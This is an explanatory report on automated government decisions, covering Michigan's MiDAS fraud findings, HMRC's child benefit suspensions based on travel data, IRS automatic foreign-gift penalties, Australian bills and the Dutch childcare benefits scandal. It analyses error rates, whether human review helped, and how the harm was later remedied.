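In July 2026 Australia still had no general rule on when a federal official must make a decision. That month the government assigned its Attorney-General to develop a framework to regulate automated decisions by federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The idea came from the Robodebt Royal Commission, which recommended in July 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported.

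Parliament was meanwhile considering the question one programme at a time. Since November 2025, assessors of older people who need care have had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool, which puts each person into a funding category based on information the assessor gathers. The assessor cannot override the result. A person placed in too low a category can go without help, although the tool is not automated enforcement because it sets levels of support and collects no debts.

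Many people who sought reassessment because their health had worsened received less support afterward than before. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many people the tool assessed and how many reviews succeeded.

The Senate passed a bill that would let assessors override the tool and require it to "support, not replace" their professional judgement. The House of Representatives had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it in July 2026. The power to override would help because the assessor has met the person and may know why the category is wrong, while a reviewer who sees only the file would have less information.

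Another 2026 bill, on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which cover exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Revenue NSW ran into legal trouble over these mental steps because no person had formed the state of mind of being "satisfied". Under the NDIS bill, a court could no longer strike down a decision simply because a computer had taken those steps. This bill, too, was not yet law in July 2026.

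This change to the law would make the computer's output valid, but it wouldn't make the computer any better at weighing someone's circumstances. A programmer would have to turn the discretion into rules or a model beforehand, and an unforeseen case would get whatever result the rules or model produced. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, argued that the bill needed much better safeguards against incorrect or unlawful decisions, and that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review.

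### What a required decision costs

Requiring a person to decide also makes decisions slower and can make them less consistent, since two assessors might put the same 80-year-old in different categories. It can also leave thousands of decisions open to legal challenge, as at Revenue NSW, because no person went through the mental step of deciding, even though doing so would have changed nothing. A law that openly lets the computer decide avoids that uncertainty, and passing one is more honest than having an official approve a list without reading it.

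These arguments are strong for a late-filing penalty that depends on a date. They are much weaker for "intentional disregard" or discretion to spare someone a penalty, because the law uses such terms so that people in different situations can get different results. Treating everyone who stays silent as a deliberate offender is consistent, but it will be wrong about anyone who never received the letters. Legal certainty also benefits the agency more than the person if it only makes a bad decision harder to challenge.

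### If nobody tells you that a machine decided

A right to ask for a person is worth little to someone who doesn't know there is anything to ask about. The laws treat silence differently:

| Rule | The person says nothing | The person objects |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | No official has to look if a law authorises the automation. Without that law or another exception, the decision is unlawful anyway. | An official must intervene if asked. |
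| UK, general rule | The organisation must explain the decision, but no official has to look. | Someone with power to change the decision reviews it. |
| UK, law enforcement bodies that withhold the usual safeguards | Someone must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. | The same. |
| US, automatic tax penalties | No supervisor has to approve. | A supervisor must approve the penalty if an employee has considered the objection. |

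Britain's general rule partly addresses the problem by requiring notice. Under the ICO's draft, the organisation has to explain the particular decision, including which factors contributed to it, and tell the person how to challenge it. A general privacy notice would not be enough. But an agency sends this explanation only if it recognises that its process is solely automated. If it wrongly believes that a quick sign-off counts as meaningful involvement, the person may not be told that a computer made the decision or that they have a right to a review. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found that organisations were already applying the concept of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

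The EU's Court of Justice described Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not the individual invokes it, so an agency cannot defend an unlawful system by pointing out that nobody complained. Someone still has to discover the system, but that could be a regulator or a journalist rather than the person affected.

The British rule for law enforcement goes further in one respect, because it can require human review even when the suspect never hears of the decision. A police force can withhold the usual safeguards when it needs to, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision. These provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, according to their official text, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The same duty could protect a benefit claimant who does not open letters, although the reconsideration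 might still come after the payment had stopped.

Australia is starting with disclosure. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of decisions that computer programs make and the personal information those programs use, if the decisions could significantly affect people (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). The duty also covers some partly automated decisions (Hamilton Locke, *Transparency in automated decision-making*).

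In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 federal agencies with authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. Better privacy policies will help lawyers and reporters find these systems, but they will do much less for someone whose card has just failed at a supermarket, because a general policy does not tell her that a computer emptied her account that morning.

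## Did staff involvement lower the error rate in Michigan's fraud system?

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system to make unemployment fraud findings against tens of thousands of people without staff involvement. Many of them heard about the accusation only after the state had penalised them, according to Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman quoted in WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. When the state later re-examined its fraud findings, it overturned 85% of those the computer had made alone and 44% of those an investigator had also handled. The investigators may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups of cases may not have been alike to begin with.

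### How the computer arrived at fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million and began issuing fraud findings in October 2013, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. It processed claims for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency and looked for fraud by comparing what claimants reported about their work with what employers reported.

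A person's right to benefits depended on what they earned in a particular week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. The agency spread the quarterly total evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly income. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no wages for the other seven would therefore appear to have hidden wages seven times.

Even a real gap in someone's reported wages does not prove fraud, because fraud requires intent. Somebody has to judge that intent, as with the American tax penalty for "intentional disregard". MiDAS used a questionnaire to assess it. In *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over the system, claimants said they had ten days to answer and that the system treated a failure to reply as fraud. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court case, the plaintiffs alleged that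 the questionnaires did not explain why the agency suspected them. The agency often sent the forms only to a person's online benefits account, which someone who had gone back to work had little reason to open.

People had 30 days to contest a fraud finding. After that, the agency could take their wages and tax refunds to collect up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud, as Michigan Public reported in *Rep. Levin* (2016). So an honest mistake that led to a $1,000 overpayment could bring a $4,000 penalty if the system classed it as fraud.

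### Staff take over

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Trained staff then had to investigate each case and decide whether it was fraud, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

By then the agency was facing a federal lawsuit, filed in April 2015 by several residents and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal organisation. The state auditor's reports came in February and April 2016, too late to have caused the change of August 2015, but they added to the pressure to reopen old cases. They found that only 8% of the fraud findings people appealed were upheld, and that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

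John Philo of the Sugar Law Center doubted that staff were really reviewing cases. He told Michigan Public in May 2016 that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". He described dozens of hearings at which the official who had signed off on an accusation admitted that they could find no basis for it. Philo represented people accused of fraud, so he would have seen an unusual number of bad cases. Still, the officials' signatures are poor evidence that anyone investigated those cases, since the officials could not explain the accusations they had approved.

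The agency settled the federal lawsuit in early 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the terms as practices it had already adopted since August 2015. The agency would:

- use wage records that it could assign to a particular week;
- make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants;
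- send fraud findings by post as well as email;
- delay collection while a person appealed a fraud finding.

Weekly wage records were probably the most useful of these for preventing errors, because they would have shown that someone who lost a job partway through a quarter earned nothing in the weeks they claimed benefits.

### What the state found when it looked again

The state at first resisted reopening old cases. Its spokesman, Ken Silfven, told WDET in May 2016 that state law barred re-examining cases more than a year old. He also said there was "nothing wrong with the system" and blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information. The US Department of Labor replied that the time limit did not apply because Michigan had been breaking federal rules when it made the accusations. The state risked losing $100 million in federal funding.

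The agency and the Department of Labor then reviewed 22,427 automatic findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). Levin pressed for a review of the remaining cases, and the agency agreed.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the complete results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. It had reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

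| Findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, first batch (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Automatic, final count (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, partial count (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The best-known comparison, 93% against 44%, therefore uses a partial count for the automatic cases and a final count for the others. Accounts also differ on the size of the second group. The commonly repeated figure of about 31,000 probably comes from subtracting the first 22,427 cases from the 53,633 that MiDAS had flagged according to the 2016 figures. The agency's final count of cases referred to an investigator was much smaller.

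"Reversed" means that the agency withdrew the finding of fraud. Reviewers asked whether the agency had overpaid the person and, if so, whether the person had tried to commit fraud. In most reversals, the agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Those people could still owe the overpayment, but not the fraud penalty.

Some findings were reversed for lack of evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding had relied on averaging a quarter's wages, a practice the Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some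 of the people cleared this way may have hidden wages.

The agency was also checking its own work, so the fraud findings it confirmed could still have been wrong. A person who had moved house or thrown away old payslips might have had no new evidence to offer.

### How much credit do the investigators deserve?

The 44% figure counts only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and leaves out anyone an investigator had cleared, so it can support very different conclusions about the investigators.

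Suppose the computer refers 1,000 cases to investigators, and 850 of them are not fraud, the same proportion as in the automatic group. If the investigators clear 732 of those 850, they catch 86% of the computer's mistakes. They uphold the other 268 cases as fraud, and 118 of those findings, or 44%, are wrong.

Now suppose the computer refers a different 1,000 cases, of which only 440 are not fraud, and the investigators approve all of them without reading any. The error rate is again 44%, but the investigators have caught no mistakes. To tell which account is right, we would need to know how many people the investigators cleared, and the agency's figures do not include that number.

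The computer did not assign cases at random, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. Investigators would seem more accurate than they were if it referred the cases with the strongest evidence of fraud, and less accurate if it referred the confusing ones. The agency also said that staff had contacted claimants in the cases they handled, so this group may have included more people who had opened their mail and offered an explanation.

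The automatic cases show how much the mix can matter. If the first 22,427 all belong to the final 40,195, the other 17,768 had a reversal rate of about 74%:

- 85% of 40,195 is about 34,200 reversals;
- subtracting the first 20,965 leaves about 13,200;
- 13,200 out of 17,768 is about 74%.

That is 19 percentage points below the rate for the first batch, and no investigator had handled either batch. The types of cases may have differed, or the reviewers may have become stricter. Either explanation could also account for part of the 41-point gap between the automatic cases and those with staff involvement.

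Investigators probably prevented some wrong findings because, unlike the computer, they could speak to people. But even if they caused the whole gap, they had still handled about 9,900 findings that the agency later withdrew.

The reasons for the reversals help explain how this happened. An investigator who accepted the agency's averaged wages would have the same false evidence as the computer. Averaging was the agency's own practice, so an investigator could make this mistake without deferring too readily to MiDAS, the kind of error that experiments have tested for. Asking the employer for weekly wages would have exposed the mistake. In another 7.5% of the reversals in the May count, or roughly 500 cases, useful information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file, but nobody had used it to correct the finding.

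No comparable figure exists for fraud findings made entirely by staff after August 2015. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions appealed to them. That figure covers decisions of every kind, and people are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the new fraud investigations were.

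### What the agency had taken, and what it gave back

The fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to state figures in MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). By late 2016 it held about $155 million, and legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Some of this money came from people who had committed fraud, so the growth does not measure how much the agency wrongly took.

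The agency had repaid $5.4 million by December 2016, and in August 2017 it put total refunds at $20.8 million. That averages about $470 per reversed finding, but most people received nothing. Among the reversals counted in May 2017, the agency owed a refund in only 13% and had paid out $722,093. It explained that in many cases it had not collected any of the penalty.

For those people, the review came years after the accusation but before the agency took money for the penalty. In the meantime, they had a fraud finding against them and a bill they might have been unable to pay. WKAR (2017) reported that the state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Democrats in the state legislature complained that the refunds did not cover families' late fees or court costs.

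Grant Bauserman's review came too late to stop the agency from taking his tax refund. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, and the agency passed his case to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. The agency took his refund on 16 June 2015. It did not read his evidence properly until September, when it declared its accusations "null and void". It later returned his money.

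Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used. He appealed in April 2015, and the agency took his tax refunds in May. It first rejected his appeal as late, then reversed that decision and cleared him in November.

Bauserman and Broe had both objected before losing any money, so an official had time to stop the collection. They sued for damages, arguing that the agency had taken their property without a fair process. The agency replied that they had complained too late and that state law already gave them other remedies. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month deadline ran from the date the agency took the money, not from the date of the accusation. The ruling saved Bauserman's and Broe's claims but not that of a third man, Karl Williams.

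In July 2022 the court ruled 4 to 3 that people can seek money from the state for violations of its constitution if no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters objected that only the legislature should create such a right. The third would have kept an older test and denied damages in this case. At this stage the court assumed the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. That October the state agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

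### What changed afterwards

In December 2016 the legislature passed a bill to write the new fraud procedures into law. Michigan's unemployment statute now bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently decide that the violation was intentional, which is a stronger safeguard than requiring an official's signature. The legislature also lowered the fraud penalties in late 2017, which reduced the harm a wrong finding could cause.

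During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agency also held up benefits to check for fraud before paying them. It froze at least 340,000 claims in 2020, Bridge Michigan reported. Freezing a claim can stop a thief from collecting the money, but a genuine claimant goes without it until someone clears the flag.

The agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed nearly all of them after a manual review, according to an audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential. It also opened 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed about 73% of them, partly through automated rules in MiDAS. These closure counts do not measure how often staff disagreed with a flag.

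MiDAS continued to make mistakes, some in claimants' favour. Programming problems caused the agency to undercount fraud penalties by at least 49.4%, according to the final pandemic audit described in The Michigan Star's *Audit*.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told the auditor that in December 2023 it was still using MiDAS while its staff were designing a replacement. These records do not show how the agency makes fraud findings in 2026, or how many of the system's accusations its investigators now reject.

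## Can a check before the money stops prevent the error?

Michigan's investigators often relied on the same averaged wages as the computer, so they repeated its mistakes. In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, had better data for finding families who had moved abroad but were still receiving child benefit. Its payroll records could show that a parent was still working in the UK. But HMRC stopped checking those records before it suspended payments to 23,794 families, most of whom turned out to be eligible.

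The IRS, the US tax agency, had a similar problem. For about a decade it automatically penalized people who reported foreign gifts late and considered their explanations afterwards. Both agencies have since moved the check earlier.

### How a holiday looked like emigration

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. It can accept a claim for a newborn and then hear nothing from the family until the child turns 16, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. So a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving the money for years.

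To find these families, HMRC had the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, compare child benefit claims with international travel records. The Home Office sent back the names of people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The records came mainly from passenger details that airlines send before departure, so they can include people who planned to fly but never boarded. At first the comparison covered only flights.

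A mother in Belfast might fly to Spain with her children in July, then return two weeks later by flying to Dublin and taking a bus across the land border. The British records include the flight out of Belfast but not the flight into Dublin, so by October she appears to have been abroad for three months. A family that flew to Paris and came home by train would look the same, as would one that cancelled its trip at the last minute.

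The Home Office had told HMRC that travel data could not establish where someone lived. They were only a starting point for further enquiries.

### The check that HMRC dropped

HMRC tested the idea between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before HMRC contacted anyone, experienced staff looked for signs of a continuing UK job in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct income tax. If the mother in Belfast had an employer, this check would probably have taken her off the list. The check required some judgement because a company director, for example, can be on a British payroll while living abroad.

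The PAYE check removed 527 of the 4,183 people whom HMRC investigated. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and immediately suspended their payments. It eventually found 61% of them ineligible.

At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the wider rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff and considered the check too complicated for them. In a written answer, a minister said the aim had been to "streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). According to the National Audit Office, however, HMRC lacked people with the skill to do the check and went ahead with the suspensions anyway.

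HMRC's internal auditors later found that staff had made this decision without a formal risk assessment or enough scrutiny from their superiors. No single senior official was responsible for the project.

The travel search had also grown from the previous 12 months to the previous five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout began. A woman who spent four months in Australia in 2021 and had a baby in 2024 could therefore lose her benefit because of an absence that ended before the child was born.

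HMRC told the National Audit Office that the suspensions were not automated, because staff decided on each one. If so, there was a human check before any money stopped. It did little good because the officials were acting on the travel data without the payroll record that could have contradicted it.

### How many families were eligible

The rollout began slowly in August 2025, and HMRC opened nearly three-quarters of the enquiries in the four weeks from 29 September. HMRC stopped each family's payments as it wrote to them, and gave them a month to prove that they lived in the UK. It sent anyone who had travelled to a European Economic Area country an untested 14-page form with 73 questions.

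By mid-October many parents were phoning, and newspapers and MPs had taken up their complaints. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, called HMRC's approach "cavalier" and the missing check a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and confirmed about 14,400 families (61%) as eligible, according to a letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to the Treasury Committee. In Northern Ireland the share was 90% (744 of 826). HMRC was therefore wrong when it said at the time that it was confident it had suspended most of the payments correctly (Revenuebenefits, *HMRC child benefit checks*).

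The earlier figures were unreliable because HMRC could clear eligible families fairly quickly but found most of the ineligible ones in January and February. Of the cases it had closed by December, 8% were ineligible, compared with 41% by February. HMRC had also made recording errors. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported in January that almost three-quarters of the families had their payments back. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) shows that HMRC corrected the number of eligible families to 13,700 in March.

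Even the July figure of 61% is not an exact error rate. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so the 9,300 it counted as ineligible may include eligible parents. It had also begun letting people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so some of those it cleared may have been ineligible.

HMRC could not calculate the average time families waited for their money. It finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. Most suspensions began between 29 September and 26 October, so families who got their payments back in mid-November had typically gone three to seven weeks without them. About 1,000 eligible families were still waiting at the end of December, roughly two months after the last suspensions.

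At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so a seven-week suspension would withhold about £315. HMRC backdated the payments when it restored them. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each.

### Suspending first and asking first

In late 2025 HMRC promised to contact parents before it stopped their money, as The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reported. It restarted the programme in March 2026 with the steps in a different order:

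| Stage | From August 2025 | From March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel records | Flights only | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Before HMRC writes | It removes a few groups, such as people who have died | It also looks for UK employment, rights under international agreements, and children born after the absence |
| First letter | Payments stop, and the family has a month to reply | Payments continue, and the family has a month to reply |
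| If the family replies | Staff read the evidence, then restart or end payments | Staff read the evidence, then continue or end payments |
| If the family does not reply | HMRC ends the payments | HMRC suspends payments and allows another month before deciding |

Under the new order, the mother in Belfast would probably never receive a letter if she had an employer. If she were self-employed, PAYE records would not show her work. HMRC now leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland, but her outward flight was to Spain, so it might still write to her. If it did, her payments would now continue while she found her tickets and bank statements.

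Marks reported that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July 2026. It had closed about 650 and found almost half of those people ineligible. The final ineligible share may be higher, because eligible cases closed sooner in the first rollout.

Slightly more than half of the people in those 650 cases were eligible, so wrong flags were still common after the extra checks. In 2025, a wrong flag stopped a family's payments at once. Now a wrongly flagged family has to do some paperwork but keeps its payments if it replies within the month. Marks did not report how many eligible families missed the deadline and lost payments under the new process.

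### What the payroll check can do, and what needs an official

Restoring the missing PAYE check would have protected only some of the families, although reports of the affair often concentrated on it. Of the 14,156 families that HMRC had cleared by April 2026, the PAYE check cleared 5,327, or 38%. The other 8,829 had to satisfy HMRC another way, such as by sending documents or telephoning. A few of them replied before HMRC restored the check, so an earlier check might have cleared somewhat more than 38%.

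The pilot is even stronger evidence that the order of the steps matters. It used the PAYE check from the start, with experienced staff, and officials read the evidence that people sent. HMRC still suspended payments to 1,411 families whom it later found eligible, because it stopped the money before asking them anything. The PAYE check had spared only 527 others from suspension.

Checking payroll is also different from having an official review the case. In the pilot, staff had to interpret the payroll records. In late October 2025, HMRC trained its temporary staff to do a simpler check for continuing UK employment, and payments restarted automatically for people who passed. HMRC was able to do this within weeks, which weakens its case for having left the check out.

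A computer could probably do much of the simpler check. It would be quick, and it would protect parents who never open HMRC's letter. But it might also clear someone who had moved to Portugal while still on a British payroll. HMRC acknowledged that the simplified check was less robust and tended to favour the claimant.

An official can consider facts that payroll records do not contain. A father who looks after his children full time has no wages on record, but he can send a bank statement showing that he buys groceries in Leeds every week. Running the payroll check first makes sense because it leaves officials with fewer letters to read and more time for people like him.

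### What an extra month costs

HMRC argues that it should suspend payments first because most people in the pilot's enquiries were ineligible, and every week of delay would send more public money to families who had left. Before the wider rollout, it estimated that the travel checks would save £366 million over five years. It put the return at about £14 for every £1 spent, a figure that includes some smaller child benefit checks.

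This argument is weaker than the savings figure suggests, because asking first delays only a small part of the saving. At 2026–27 rates, an extra month of benefit costs about £118 for a family with one child and £195 for a family with two. If HMRC had paid all 9,300 ineligible families for one more month, the cost would have been:

- about £1.1 million if each family had one child;
- about £1.8 million if each had two.

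HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million, so the extra month would have cost about 2% or 3% of that. HMRC could also try to recover the money, although that may be difficult if a family has moved abroad.

The rollout's problems reduced the savings much more than a month's wait would have. HMRC stopped opening enquiries for four months while it dealt with the errors, then restarted at 50 a week. It saved less than the £128 million it had expected in the first year, which the National Audit Office attributes to fewer completed enquiries. By September 2026 Marks expected the five-year total to fall below the government's published estimate of £350 million.

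HMRC is considering searching a longer period of travel data to make up some of the difference. Marks promised safeguards against opening enquiries into absences before the benefit award. These would address cases like that of the woman who went to Australia before her baby was born, but searching a longer period would also increase the chance that someone's journey home is missing from the records.

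The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC measure people's experience of its checks alongside the money saved, and reassess the risks if it cannot find suitable staff. It did not want HMRC to stop using travel data. In March 2026, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had raised a broader concern that the government was not doing enough to assure the public that it used data appropriately to find fraud.

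### The penalty for reporting a gift late

The IRS penalised people for filing late before reading their explanations. Americans who receive gifts or inheritances totalling more than $100,000 in a year from a foreign individual or estate must normally report them on Part IV of Form 3520. Many do not realise this because they owe no income tax on them.

The penalty is 5% of the gift for each month or part of a month that the form is late, up to 25%, according to IRS staff guidance. Someone who inherits $200,000 from abroad and files three months late could face a penalty of 3 × 5% × $200,000 = $30,000. After five months, the penalty would reach its maximum of $50,000.

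The law lets the IRS waive the penalty if the person had "reasonable cause" for filing late. Deciding this requires judgement, but for years the IRS's computer charged the penalty as soon as a late form arrived. No employee reviewed the case first, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers. The rule requiring supervisors to approve penalties did not protect people because it exempts penalties calculated automatically.

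People could ask the IRS to cancel the penalty afterwards, and the requests often succeeded. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *IRS Hears Concerns from TAS and Practitioners* gives figures for 2018 to 2021, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Most Serious Problem #8* (2021) gives earlier ones for penalties on certain foreign business reports:

| Type of report | Share of penalties cancelled | Share of the money cancelled |
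|---|---|---|
| Foreign gifts and inheritances | 67% | 78% |
| Foreign trusts | 67% | 54% |
| Certain foreign businesses | 55% | 71% |

The IRS cancelled more than $179 million a year in gift penalties alone. If that was 78% of all gift penalties, the IRS charged about $230 million a year and let about $50 million stand.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service reasonably regards the high cancellation rate as evidence of frequent mistakes, but the rate is not an exact measure of them. The IRS may have cancelled some penalties out of leniency, and some people with good excuses may never have asked for cancellation. Expert help also seems to matter. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that larger businesses were more likely to get one of the foreign business penalties cancelled, and it assumes that they had advisers who knew the rules.

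Canceling a penalty later is also a poor substitute for checking it early when the sums are this large. Even among people who reported incomes of $400,000 or less, the average gift penalty was more than $235,000. They could appeal within the IRS after it had charged them, but to go to court they had to pay first and sue for a refund.

Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Upholds IRS Authority to Assess Foreign Gift Penalty* (2026) describes a taxpayer who received about $287,000 in wedding gifts from family in China in 2017 and did not report them on time. The IRS reduced the late-reporting penalty on appeal, and the taxpayer paid it and sued. In May 2026 the court upheld the IRS's power to charge such penalties. Mondaq's *Failure to File IRS Form 3520* discusses *Huang v. United States*, in which a court allowed a taxpayer to argue that relying on consumer tax software was a reasonable excuse.

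### Did the IRS keep its promise?

In October 2024, the IRS announced that it had stopped charging automatic penalties on late gift reports. It also promised to start reading the explanations attached to late trust reports before charging a penalty. On 20 November 2024, it changed its staff manual to say that employees should consider an explanation attached to either kind of report before they charge a penalty by hand.

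The new practice appears to still be in place. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improve Administration of International Information Return Penalties*, updated in May 2026, lists the change to the manual as complete and does not report a reversal. But it does not include the number of penalties the IRS has charged or cancelled since the change, so it cannot show whether the error rate has fallen.

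The commitment on that page is also narrower than the one in the 2024 announcement. According to the page, the IRS will stop the automatic penalty if an explanation is attached and the IRS accepts it. Suppose two sisters each inherit $200,000 and file the form five months late. One attaches a letter explaining that her accountant did not know about the form, and the other attaches nothing. Under the announcement, neither should receive an automatic penalty. Under the page's wording, the second sister might still be charged $50,000, even if she had the same excuse.

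The IRS still charges some other international reporting penalties automatically. It rejected a proposal to change this, arguing that the penalties encourage people to comply and help it gather information about tax evasion, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024). It also argued that different procedures for different penalties would cause confusion and extra work, and pointed out that people can appeal within the agency before they pay.

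These reasons support having a penalty, but not charging it before the IRS reads an explanation it already has. The point about extra work is also doubtful. The IRS later cancels two-thirds of the gift penalties, so staff have to read the explanations anyway, often after an appeal.

In the *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a list of proposed laws, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, asks Congress to bring penalties of this kind under the procedures that let people go to the US Tax Court before they pay. Without such a law, the protection for gift reports depends largely on the IRS's manual, which the agency can rewrite.

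### When an early check works

HMRC could correct many of its wrong flags because it already had a separate record in payroll data. Employers supply that data, so a flight missing from the travel records does not affect it. Checking the same travel records again would have been much less useful.

The IRS cannot learn from such a record why someone filed a gift report late, so it has to rely on the person's explanation. An early check protects the person only if an employee reads that explanation and can decide not to charge the penalty.

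People also need to be able to answer the questions. HMRC's new first form has at most 18 questions, compared with 73 on the longer form in 2025, and parents no longer need letters from a school and a doctor. Since April 2026 they have been able to send evidence online.

People need to keep receiving their money during this process, and 1,411 eligible families in HMRC's pilot did not. Even with that safeguard, both agencies' new procedures protect people less if they don't respond. HMRC still suspends payments after a month without a reply, and under the IRS's manual, staff are to consider an explanation only if the taxpayer has attached one.

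## What happens when past decisions must be redone by hand?

HMRC could restore most eligible families' child benefit within about three months because the suspensions were recent and it could clear many of the parents using payroll records. Decisions are much harder to re-examine when they are ten years old. The Netherlands is still compensating parents whom it wrongly treated as childcare benefit cheats. Denmark shut down a debt collection system in 2015 and still has debts that people can't pay off. In India, the state of Telangana had to recheck families whose food ration cards it had cancelled by computer.

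### Who did the harm in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of a family's nursery bills. From 2013 the tax authority's benefits office used a self-learning model to score applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes, and officials examined those with the highest scores. For part of that time the model used whether the applicant was a Dutch national as a factor, which the country's data protection authority later ruled discriminatory.

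The model selected people, and officials then stopped their payments, asked them for years of paperwork and set their debts. A parent who had received €12,000 in a year and failed to pay €200 of her own share of the nursery bill could have to repay the full €12,000. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and their customers, so some parents became suspects even though the model hadn't selected them.

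The test for recognising victims reflects the officials' part. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament, lists five signs that the office was biased against a parent:

- it stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case;
- it asked for too many documents;
- it put the parent through a "zero tolerance" investigation;
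- it found something missing and did not ask for it;
- it refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

A parent can meet these criteria whether or not the model flagged them. The Netherlands had human review throughout, and much of the damage happened during that review.

### The three stages of recovery

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wronged. A new recovery organisation, UHT, assesses the applications. The responsible minister's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), describes how it works.

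UHT began with a quick first test of whether the parent appeared to be a victim. Those who passed received the €30,000.

In the full assessment that came next, a personal caseworker went through the records for each year, wrote down the parent's account and apologised if the government had wronged them. Parents receive 25% of the amount they lost as compensation for financial damage, and €500 for every half-year that the trouble lasted. If UHT planned to reject any of the years a parent had claimed for, an independent committee reviewed the case. In 2025 the committee disagreed with UHT in just over 3% of cases.

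A mother who wrongly lost €8,000 and had problems for eight years would be due €2,000 for financial damage and €8,000 for distress (€500 for each of 16 half-years). With the lost €8,000 added, the total is €18,000, which is below the minimum, so she would receive €30,000.

The last stage covers further damage, such as a lost home, job or business. By the end of 2025, 3,348 parents had received compensation for this.

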